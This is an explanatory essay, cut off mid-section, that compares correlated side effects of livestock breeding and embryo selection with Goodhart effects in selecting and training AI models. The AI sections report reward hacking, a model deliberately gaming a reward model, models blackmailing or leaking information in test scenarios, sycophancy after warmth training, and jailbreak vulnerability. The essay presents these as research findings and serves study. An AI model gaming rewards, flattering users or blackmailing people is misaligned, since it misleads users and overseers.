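The average Dutch cow gave 4,029 kilograms of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 in 1996, an increase of about 80% in perhaps nine generations. The table gives the range of genetic correlations between milk yield and fertility that Rauw and colleagues collected for cows after their first calving. All are unfavorable, because a higher value on these fertility measures means a less fertile cow.

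| Fertility measure | Genetic correlation with milk yield |
|---|---|
| Days from calving to first insemination | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Days from calving to next conception | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| Inseminations per conception | 0.12 to 0.67 |
| Days between calvings | 0.32 to 0.66 |

Most of these are much stronger than the unfavorable correlations between ability and psychiatric disorders, the largest of which was 0.22, for autism.

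Selection experiments suggest a smaller effect on fertility than the correlations do. The largest difference came from a 20-year experiment in which high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive again, compared with 74 days for unselected cows, but that result was based on only 20 animals. In a 17-year experiment with 1,056 Jerseys, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and an experiment with 625 Holsteins found no difference in trend.

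Cows with higher genetic merit for milk generally had more mastitis (udder infection) and leg problems, but fewer ovarian cysts. Oltenacu (2007) reports that the rate of lameness in British dairy herds rose from under 10% before 1980 to over 20% after 1990. This rise can't be attributed to selection alone, because housing and feeding also affect lameness.

### Does extra growth use up energy the body needs?

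Rauw and colleagues explain the side effects with resource allocation theory. An animal's reproductive success is roughly the product of several components, such as the number of litters and the size of each, while its energy use is the sum of what each component takes. Suppose an animal has 10 units of energy to divide between two components. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, but a split of 8 and 2 gives only 16. Natural selection therefore favors a balance, and breeders who select for one component upset it. On this theory, traits missing from the breeding goal lose energy first.

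Selection for fast growth does not always reduce the energy an animal uses to maintain its body. Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, checked the theory of such trade-offs against experiments and breed comparisons. The theory predicts that fast-growing lines should use less energy on maintenance, but 10 of 21 comparisons showed no difference. Fast-growing poultry usually did use less, while fast-growing pigs used more in all four comparisons. Selection for animals that need less feed generally reduced the energy they used on maintenance without harming their survival or later reproduction. These results are evidence against a general law under which parents who select embryos for ability should expect harm elsewhere in the child's body.

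So the side effects are real, but a fixed energy budget explains them poorly, at least for animals with plenty of feed. It may explain more where feed is short. For instance, high-yielding Western dairy breeds cannot maintain their milk yield, health and fertility in tropical heat on limited feed. For embryos, the survey removes one reason to assume that higher ability must come with a hidden downside.

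### Why genetic correlations change under selection

A genetic correlation describes a population at one time. It depends on how common each variant is, and selection changes that.

In a simple example, two variants affect both milk yield and fertility. Each copy of variant A raises both traits by one unit, while each copy of variant B raises milk yield by one unit and lowers fertility by one. A variant with frequency p contributes 2p(1 − p) × (effect on milk yield) × (effect on fertility) to the genetic covariance. If both variants have a frequency of 50%, their contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the genetic correlation is zero.

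Now suppose breeders value the two traits equally. Variant A improves both, so selection raises its frequency to 90%, while B's effects cancel out and its frequency stays at 50%. A's contribution to the covariance falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but B's is still −0.5, so the covariance is −0.32. The genetic variance of each trait is 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68, which makes the correlation −0.32 ÷ 0.68 = −0.47. The traits were uncorrelated at the start but are now negatively correlated, because selection has used up most of the variation that was good for both.

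Dairy cattle may provide an example. Rauw and colleagues cite a review in which studies before 1970 found little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility, while studies after 1975 more often found one. These were observed associations, not genetic correlations, and farms changed over the same period, so the example is only suggestive.

Despite such conflicts, most selection experiments that ran for more than 30 generations reached no limit in traits such as growth and litter size, according to Douhard and colleagues. The selected trait can therefore keep improving while its side effects become worse than the original correlations predicted.

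### Selecting hens by the survival of the cage

Laying hens kept in groups may peck each other to death. Farmers usually trim the birds' beaks to prevent this, which hurts the birds. Breeders could instead count pecks and select the gentlest hens. In one experiment, this reduced pecking within three generations, but counting pecks takes far too much time for commercial use.

William Muir found a way to select against pecking without observing it. In an experiment that began in 1982, he housed each family of hens (daughters of the same rooster) in a shared cage, left their beaks intact, and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the cage performed. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens housed alone, which had no cagemates to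 peck them. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, largely because the hens lived longer.

The usual method, selecting the best individuals, can make the problem worse. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the reason as a formula:

total genetic effect = effect on own survival + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate's survival

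Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life and take 2 days from each of her eight cage mates. Her total effect is 10 − (8 × 2) = −6 days. A breeder who looks only at each hen's own survival will choose her, and the next generation will die younger. Using estimates from crossbred hens, Ellen and colleagues predict that selecting individuals among unrelated cage mates would shorten survival by about 8 days per generation, while selecting groups of full sisters would lengthen it by about 24. In purebred hens, the effects on a hen's own survival and on her cage mates' survival did not clearly conflict, so individual selection should work.

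*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a comparison of Muir's line with unselected hens and a commercial line that breeders had selected in single-hen cages. The commercial hens laid more eggs than Muir's when each hen lived alone. In cages of 12, with intact beaks and full light, 89% of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 20% of Muir's. The commercial breeders had measured productivity accurately, but in a setting where aggression did no damage.

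Group selection reduced pecking because pecking killed hens, and Muir counted the survivors. This method would have missed any harm that did not lower survival or egg production. Embryo selection has no equivalent to group selection, because no score measures how a child's genes affect classmates or siblings.

### The Smith-Hazel index

When breeders can measure the traits they care about, they can combine them in a selection index, one score with a chosen weight for each trait. The standard method for finding the weights is the Smith-Hazel index, named after H. Fairfield Smith, who developed it for plants in 1936, and Lanoy Hazel, who adapted it to livestock in 1943. In words:

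weights = inverse of (covariances among the scores) × (covariances between scores and traits) × (values of the traits)

In symbols, the weights are b = P⁻¹Ga, and a candidate's index is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are its scores. The vector a contains what the breeder thinks one unit of each trait is worth. G converts those values into the worth of each score, and P⁻¹ corrects for information the scores share.

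Take a couple with ten embryos, an ability score and an autism score. As before, the ability score has an effect of 0.45 on ability and about 0.06 on autism liability. Suppose the autism score has an effect of 0.15 on autism liability and 0.05 on ability, and that the two scores correlate at 0.07. The parents consider one standard deviation of ability worth 1 and one standard deviation of autism liability worth −1. The worth of each score is then:

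ability score: 0.45 × 1 + 0.06 × (−1) = 0.39

autism score: 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × (−1) = −0.10

Correcting for the overlap between the scores gives the weights:

b₁ = (0.39 + 0.07 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.07²) = 0.40

b₂ = (−0.10 − 0.07 × 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.07²) = −0.13

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so the parents should rank the embryos by the ability score minus 0.32 times the autism score.

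If they instead want autism liability to stay exactly where it is, the two contributions to it have to cancel: 0.06b₁ + 0.15b₂ = 0. The index is then the ability score minus 0.40 times the autism score. Its effect on ability, per standard deviation of the index, is:

(0.45 − 0.40 × 0.05) ÷ √(1 + 0.40² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.07) = 0.41

Multiplying by 1.09 for the best of ten embryos and by 15 IQ points gives a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 for selection on ability alone. Holding autism liability steady reduces the gain by about 0.7 IQ points.

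| Rule for ranking ten embryos | Weight on the autism score | Gain in IQ points | Shift in autism liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 0 | 7.3 | +0.065 |
| Both traits valued equally | −0.32 | 6.9 | +0.013 |
| Autism liability held steady | −0.40 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Autism liability valued three times as much | −1.4 | 3.7 | −0.10 |

Compared with single-trait selection, valuing the traits equally removes four fifths of the side effect and reduces the IQ gain by less than half a point. Actively lowering the liability reduces the gain much more.

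An index's weights depend on accurate estimates of the covariances between traits. Muir and colleagues selected quail on an optimal index of each bird's effect on itself and on its cage mates. The index worked much better than ordinary selection but fell short of the predicted gains, probably because of errors in the estimated covariances. They add that selection itself changes the covariances, so breeders have to keep re-estimating them. Parents who select only once don't have to do this, but their index may still rely on correlations estimated in unrelated people. If the true correlation among siblings is weaker, they give up some gain in ability in order to avoid a side effect that would have been smaller than predicted.

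### How dairy breeders added fertility

Breeders neglected fertility partly because milk was easier to record. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes how traits that are easy to measure and fairly heritable came to dominate breeding goals, while health and fertility traits, which are harder to measure and less heritable, were neglected. Low heritability also makes these traits slower to recover, because a bull needs many daughters before his effect on fertility becomes clear.

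Around 2000, breeders shifted much of the selection pressure from milk to health and reproduction, according to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source of agricultural teaching material. In 2003, the main American index, Net Merit, added a measure of how readily a bull's daughters become pregnant. Around 2010, breeders began to use genomic selection, which scores a calf from its DNA, much as a polygenic score does for an embryo. They no longer had to wait for records from a bull's daughters.

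A 2016 study of American Holsteins led by Adriana García-Ruiz reported that the genetic trend in daughters' pregnancy rate, which had been close to zero, became strongly favorable after genomic selection began. The yearly genetic gain in milk yield also rose by half or more, because breeders could choose young bulls years earlier. The index divided selection pressure between more traits, but the total pressure was much greater. Rauw and colleagues had warned in 1998 that DNA methods could speed up the side effects of selection for production alone, but once fertility was in the index, those methods sped up its recovery.

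The fertility result from one American breed doesn't show that indexes have solved the general problem. Douhard and colleagues consider it unclear whether breeders now give health and fertility enough weight to stop both traits from declining. New side effects keep appearing, such as abnormal breast muscle in fast-growing chickens, and breeders can add a trait to the index only after someone notices it.

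### Health indexes for embryos

The company Genomic Prediction has applied the same idea to embryos. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, define its health index as:

index = sum over diseases of (years of life lost to the disease) × (average risk − embryo's risk)

If a disease shortens life by 10 years, the average risk is 10% and an embryo's risk is 7%, the embryo's lower risk adds 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 years to its index. If a second disease shortens life by 5 years, the average risk is 4% and the embryo's risk is 6%, the embryo's higher risk subtracts 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 years.

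They tested the index on 11,883 pairs of adult siblings from UK Biobank by checking how often the sibling with the better index had each disease. The risk was lower for all 11 diseases in the index. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) reports reductions from 4% for testicular cancer to 46.9% for heart attacks. The results for testicular cancer and melanoma could easily be due to chance.

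The 47% reduction for heart attack looks too high if the comparison is with a randomly chosen sibling. With only two siblings to choose from, the correlated-response formula implies that the score would have to explain around half of the variation in liability. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* reports a newer set of 17 disease scores, which explain at most 21%, for type 2 diabetes. The 47% figure would be more plausible as a comparison between the better and the worse sibling.

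Treff and colleagues report no negative pleiotropy, but this holds only for the 11 diseases their index was designed to reduce. Five of these (heart attack, coronary artery disease, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes) are closely related, so their risks would be expected to fall together. The index included no psychiatric disorders or dementia. They also cite research in which the variants that predict different diseases hardly overlap, but that research covers only the limited sets of variants in particular predictors. Researchers using MiXeR to analyze the whole genome find thousands of shared variants.

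Still, selecting against one disease tends to lower the risk of others or leave it unchanged, because most genetic correlations between diseases are positive or close to zero. Munday and Savulescu note, for instance, that high schizophrenia scores are also associated with more anxiety, substance use and suicidal behavior. When two diseases have a negative genetic correlation, an index that includes both can offset much of the harm.

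Adding unrelated traits to an index reduces the gain in each one. If k scores are uncorrelated and weighted equally, each trait gains 1/√k as much as it would if selected alone. With four traits, a couple with ten embryos would gain about 3.7 IQ points instead of 7.3, and half the possible improvement in each of the other three traits. Added across all four, the gain is 4 × ½ = 2 times what selecting on a single trait would give. An index is therefore better for parents who care about several traits, but worse for those who care only about ability.

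### What an index cannot protect

Suppose the autism score had an effect of only 0.05 on liability, instead of the 0.15 in the autism example. With equal values, the best index would then give the score a weight of only −0.11, and autism liability would still rise by 0.059, compared with 0.065 under selection on ability alone. Parents could hold liability steady only by giving the score a weight of −1.2. Selection would then depend mostly on a noisy score, and the gain in ability would fall from 7.3 IQ points to about 4.5.

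Selection on an index does not directly protect a trait that the index leaves out, such as honesty in an AI. The trait changes along with the scored traits it correlates with, as cow fertility did when breeders recorded only milk.

Someone also has to choose how much weight each trait in the index gets. A dairy breeder can base the weights on the price of milk and the cost of replacing a cow that fails to conceive. Treff and colleagues used years of life lost, which they acknowledge leaves out quality of life, so a painful condition that rarely kills gets almost no weight. AI developers who combine several rewards also have to decide how much weight to give each one.

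Embryo selection has nothing like a milk price to set the weights in an index. Munday and Savulescu propose regulating selection by a trait's expected effect on the child's well-being, and argue that without regulation the market will decide such questions. A company that offers a ready-made index has already decided how many IQ points offset a given risk. Parents can set their own weights instead, but then they face a long report of probabilities. Capalbo and colleagues list choice overload among the harms of embryo screening.

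### One choice among ten siblings and fifty generations of breeding

Choosing the best of ten embryos for ability raises liability to autism by 0.065 standard deviations, which barely changes the risk. If fifty generations each added the same amount, liability would rise by 3.25 standard deviations, and the share of people above today's threshold for a diagnosis would rise from 2% to about 88%. This is not a forecast, because the correlation would not stay constant for so long, but it shows how a side effect too small for one family to notice could build up into something like the broilers' leg problems.

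A single choice among embryos also leaves the population's variants about as common as they were, so the genetic correlations have no time to change. But breeders repeatedly mate selected animals with each other, which produces combinations of variants that no earlier animal had.

Some livestock problems have causes that embryo selection doesn't share. Van Marle-Köster and Visser attribute the spread of several inherited defects in dairy cattle to the heavy use of a few prized bulls, whose descendants then mated with each other. Choosing among a couple's own embryos doesn't increase inbreeding. Other problems come from single mutations with large effects, whereas polygenic scores are mostly sums of small effects. One large-effect mutation, for example, gives some cattle extra muscle but makes calving difficult.

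Breeders see their mistakes sooner than parents do. Leg failure in broilers appears within six weeks. Even so, Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change in breeding goals takes five to ten years to alter the genetic trend in commercial herds and flocks. Parents who select for ability in 2026 may not learn whether their child has bipolar disorder until the 2040s, and by then other couples could have been using the same score for nearly twenty years.

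## Selecting AI outputs by a proxy score

AI developers often generate several outputs from the same prompt (the user's question or instruction), score each one and keep the one with the highest score, much as parents do with embryos. This is called best-of-n sampling. The outputs differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

The scores usually come from a reward model, a second AI model that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human raters compare many pairs of answers, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit their choices:

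chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B is 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that best-of-n sampling needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, whereas training on the reward model's scores can also alter its behavior on other tasks.

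### The best of ten answers

Suppose the reward score and the real quality of the answers are jointly normal. Both then follow bell curves, and expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. As with embryos, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If score and quality correlate at 0.5, then:

gain in quality = 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 standard deviations

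The embryo formula had an extra factor of 0.71 because siblings' scores vary less than strangers'. Answers to the same prompt are like siblings, so the standard deviations and the correlation here must describe answers to one prompt. A reward model could correlate well with quality across prompts just by giving high scores to answers to easy questions, which wouldn't help in choosing between ten answers to a hard question.

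As in embryo selection, choosing outputs by a proxy score produces a correlated response in properties that nobody scores. Each property shifts in proportion to its correlation with the proxy. If answer length correlates with the score at 0.3, the chosen answer is on average 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 standard deviations longer. If candor about uncertainty correlates at −0.1, it falls by an average of 0.15 standard deviations.

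### How far selection can shift a model's answers

Selection makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Researchers measure the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the answers that the new system gives. For best-of-n sampling:

divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

For ten answers the limit is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. The formula follows from how much selection changes each answer's probability. An answer that outscores a share u of the model's answers wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With ten draws, the best answers become ten times as likely and a median answer about a fiftieth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the formula.

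*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Its divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts.

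Best-of-n sampling can make no answer more than n times as likely, so a small n also limits the damage. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million runs, best-of-ten sampling gives it at most once in 100,000 runs. With n = 60,000, that answer could appear in about 6% of runs.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Under joint normality, stricter selection always improves quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways selecting on a measure can go wrong. The joint-normal calculation includes only the mildest, the regressional effect.

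The regressional effect occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a proxy score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and its errors are independent of quality, the errors have three times the variance of quality. The winning answer then appears to be 3.08 standard deviations of quality better than a random answer, but on average it is only 0.77 better, a quarter as much.

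In the extremal effect, the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and strong selection produces answers that are longer than is useful.

The causal effect occurs when someone changes the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more. Best-of-n sampling only selects among existing outputs, so strictly speaking the causal effect doesn't apply. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for cases where length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing long answers then adds length without adding information.

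An adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An AI model that could tell which answers a reward model scores too highly might deliberately produce them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

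### When large errors are too common

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. In this model, the effect of stricter selection depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of six standard deviations happens about once in a billion cases. If they follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous errors are far more common, and an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality.

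The table also uses a term from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, who introduced the label "benign".

| Case | Example | The goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Goal and error both follow bell curves | Keeps rising, although the proxy becomes worse at ranking the top candidates |
| Weak | The goal has a maximum and the error is exponential | Levels off below the maximum |
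| Strong | The goal has a maximum and the error follows a power law | Rises at first, then falls |

As a simple example of the strong case, suppose score and quality correlate at 0.5 among ordinary answers, but one answer in 1,000 contains something that causes the reward model to score it far too high. The size of the error varies from case to case and is unrelated to quality. Whenever the candidates include such an answer, one will therefore be selected, and its expected quality is only average.

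| Answers drawn | Chance that a misread answer wins | Quality gain without such errors | Quality gain with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.93 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested only the best of ten would hardly notice the problem, yet drawing 10,000 answers would wipe out the entire gain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is too pessimistic when errors are huge but very rare, as in the example, where best-of-ten sampling works well. In such cases, how many draws are taken relative to how often the errors occur is a better guide than the correlation.

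El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. The proxy measure underestimated how quickly this happens, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the program, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not regard this toy model as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that selecting on a measure highly correlated with the goal can still pick a version far worse than the best one.

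In the example of the misread answers, the worst outcome is average quality, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. If goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, strict selection remains benign even when the two are correlated. But in a heavy-tailed example where the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors, strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example, so the outcome depends on which candidates the errors favor as well as on how heavy the tail is.

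Quality can fall even without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems where the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Suppose half the answers are correct, with an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 76% of answers scoring above 1.5 are correct. This share falls to 50% above 4.5 and only 10% above 6, because the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The decline would go unnoticed for a long time, since only about one in 57,000 answers scores above 6.

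Developers who train a model on reward scores often add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this may not help when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a certain answer, and that answer gets an absurdly high score. Raising the chance to one in 1,000 adds only about 0.02 to the divergence but can raise the average score enormously, without making typical answers any better. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is evidence against the worst cases for models of that kind, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

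### Proxies that leave out something people value

Optimizing a proxy can do harm even if the proxy has no measurement error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can total at most 100.

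The numbers below are an illustration that satisfies this limit.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization at first moves attention to neglected features, and everyone gains. Later, it takes attention from diversity and well-being when they are already scarce, and the total benefit ends up lower than at the start.

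Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If an AI system optimizes any fixed proxy that omits a valued feature, and does so far enough, total value will fall below any given level. The proof assumes that the valued features compete for limited resources, that the trade-offs between them eventually become bad, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low.

The theorem depends on the assumption of shared resources, because only then does reducing unscored features free resources for the scored ones. Without that assumption, an omitted feature might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on its correlation with the proxy. Some properties of an AI's answer do compete, as when praise for the user takes up room in a 200-word answer that a warning might need, but accuracy and politeness hardly do. The evidence from livestock was similarly mixed, since fast-growing animals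 often did not use less energy to maintain their bodies. The theorem therefore applies better to a powerful system that can keep reallocating resources than to a choice between ten answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either stopping the system from changing the features that the proxy omits or continuing to update the proxy, much as dairy breeders did when they added fertility to their index. Updating works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

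*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on a shared budget. It assumes a complex world in which most possible outcomes are worth little to people. A sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed score for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe in such a world, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe under the same assumptions, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

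### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality changes when selection on a reward model's score becomes too strong. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. Then they selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model.

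The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes the initial gain, and β describes the later decline. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, but it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because divergence grows slowly with n, going somewhat past the best n lowers the score only slightly. If the score peaked at about 150 answers, three quarters of the maximum gain would remain at 22,000 answers, and all of it would be gone only at about 24 million.

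The decline also means that the errors were not purely regressional, since independent bell-curve errors would have let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal errors. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using a larger model to write the answers did not make overoptimization noticeably worse. The experiment does not measure any gap between the gold model and what people want, so it probably understates the problem.

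### Newer reward models and ways to limit the damage

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

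The same mathematics explains why extra embryos bring diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimization to using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a bell curve. In their theoretical formula, 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula also indicates how far to optimize, because the sensible n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Real gold scores fit a bell curve only approximately. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

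As selection increases, true quality can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall before it rises. If there is a single peak, developers can search for it by checking quality at several values of n, the number of answers drawn. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses only the reward scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many answers. Its stopping method is designed for problems where the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

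Another option is soft best-of-n, which favors high-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored those whose scores were too optimistic. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of safety limits.

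Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake has less effect on the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that averaging reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it. The paper instead proposes pessimism, which lowers scores that are likely to be overestimates without retraining the reward model.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimization. It treats the strong case as the plausible default. Kwa and colleagues' measurements do not support that for the reward models they examined, and the regular curves in the gold-model experiments suggest that developers can estimate a peak for a familiar kind of task. But those experiments had a gold score to check against. If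 people cannot reliably judge the answers, a developer cannot see the decline, and keeping n small is safer.

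## What training on one measure does to other AI behaviour

Unlike best-of-n sampling, training changes an AI model's parameters, so it can alter answers to questions unrelated to the training. For example, models that researchers trained to sound warmer made more factual errors. Side effects like this are correlated responses. They are easier to measure in AI than in people because researchers can train two copies of the same model differently and compare them.

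### Measuring a side effect of training

Researchers first choose a battery of behaviors that the training won't score, and test the original model on all of them. They then train one copy on the target behavior and a control copy on data that is as similar as possible but lacks it. Finally, they repeat the tests on both copies and report the size of each change:

side effect = change in the trained copy − change in the control copy

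Suppose a model gets 20% of factual questions wrong. A copy trained for friendliness gets 29% wrong, and a copy given the same amount of training on neutral text gets 21% wrong. The side effect of the friendliness training is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. The copy trained on neutral text is a control, like the unselected line of chickens that researchers raised alongside modern broilers.

### Why comparing existing models is not enough

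An easier approach is to check whether the more capable models already on the market are also safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that the answer depended on the safety measure. Models with better general knowledge were better at telling unsafe AI actions from harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognizing harmless actions as harmless (0.16). In fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable models behaved worse (−0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

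Small samples can also produce false trade-offs. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures, recognizing harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Safety may not be a single trait. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Benchmarks of the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but scores on benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often had correlations with each other near or below zero.

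These correlations can mislead for the same reason that population effects can mislead in genetics. Models from different companies differ in size, data and safety training, just as unrelated people differ in upbringing. If a company spends heavily on both capability and safety, the two will look linked even if neither affects the other. Training two copies of one model differently and comparing them avoids this problem.

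### Training for warmth

One of the most carefully designed studies is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute. They took real conversations between people and AI models and rewrote the models' answers in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. The training set had 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers trained five models on this set and tested them on questions with known answers.

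| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates, which were originally between 4% and 35%, rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs is called sycophancy.

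As a control, the researchers rewrote the same answers in a cold, concise style and trained three of the models on those. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten conversations does not in itself make models less accurate. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points.

Standard capability tests would have missed the problem. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. But Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. A test suite with only one test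 of harmful requests can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting others. If so, different training data should weaken the link. Cheung and Yang trained on data that paired disagreeable users with warm but calming answers, and report that this reduced jailbreaks, which suggests that warmth and weaker safety can be at least partly separated.

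### Training on insecure code

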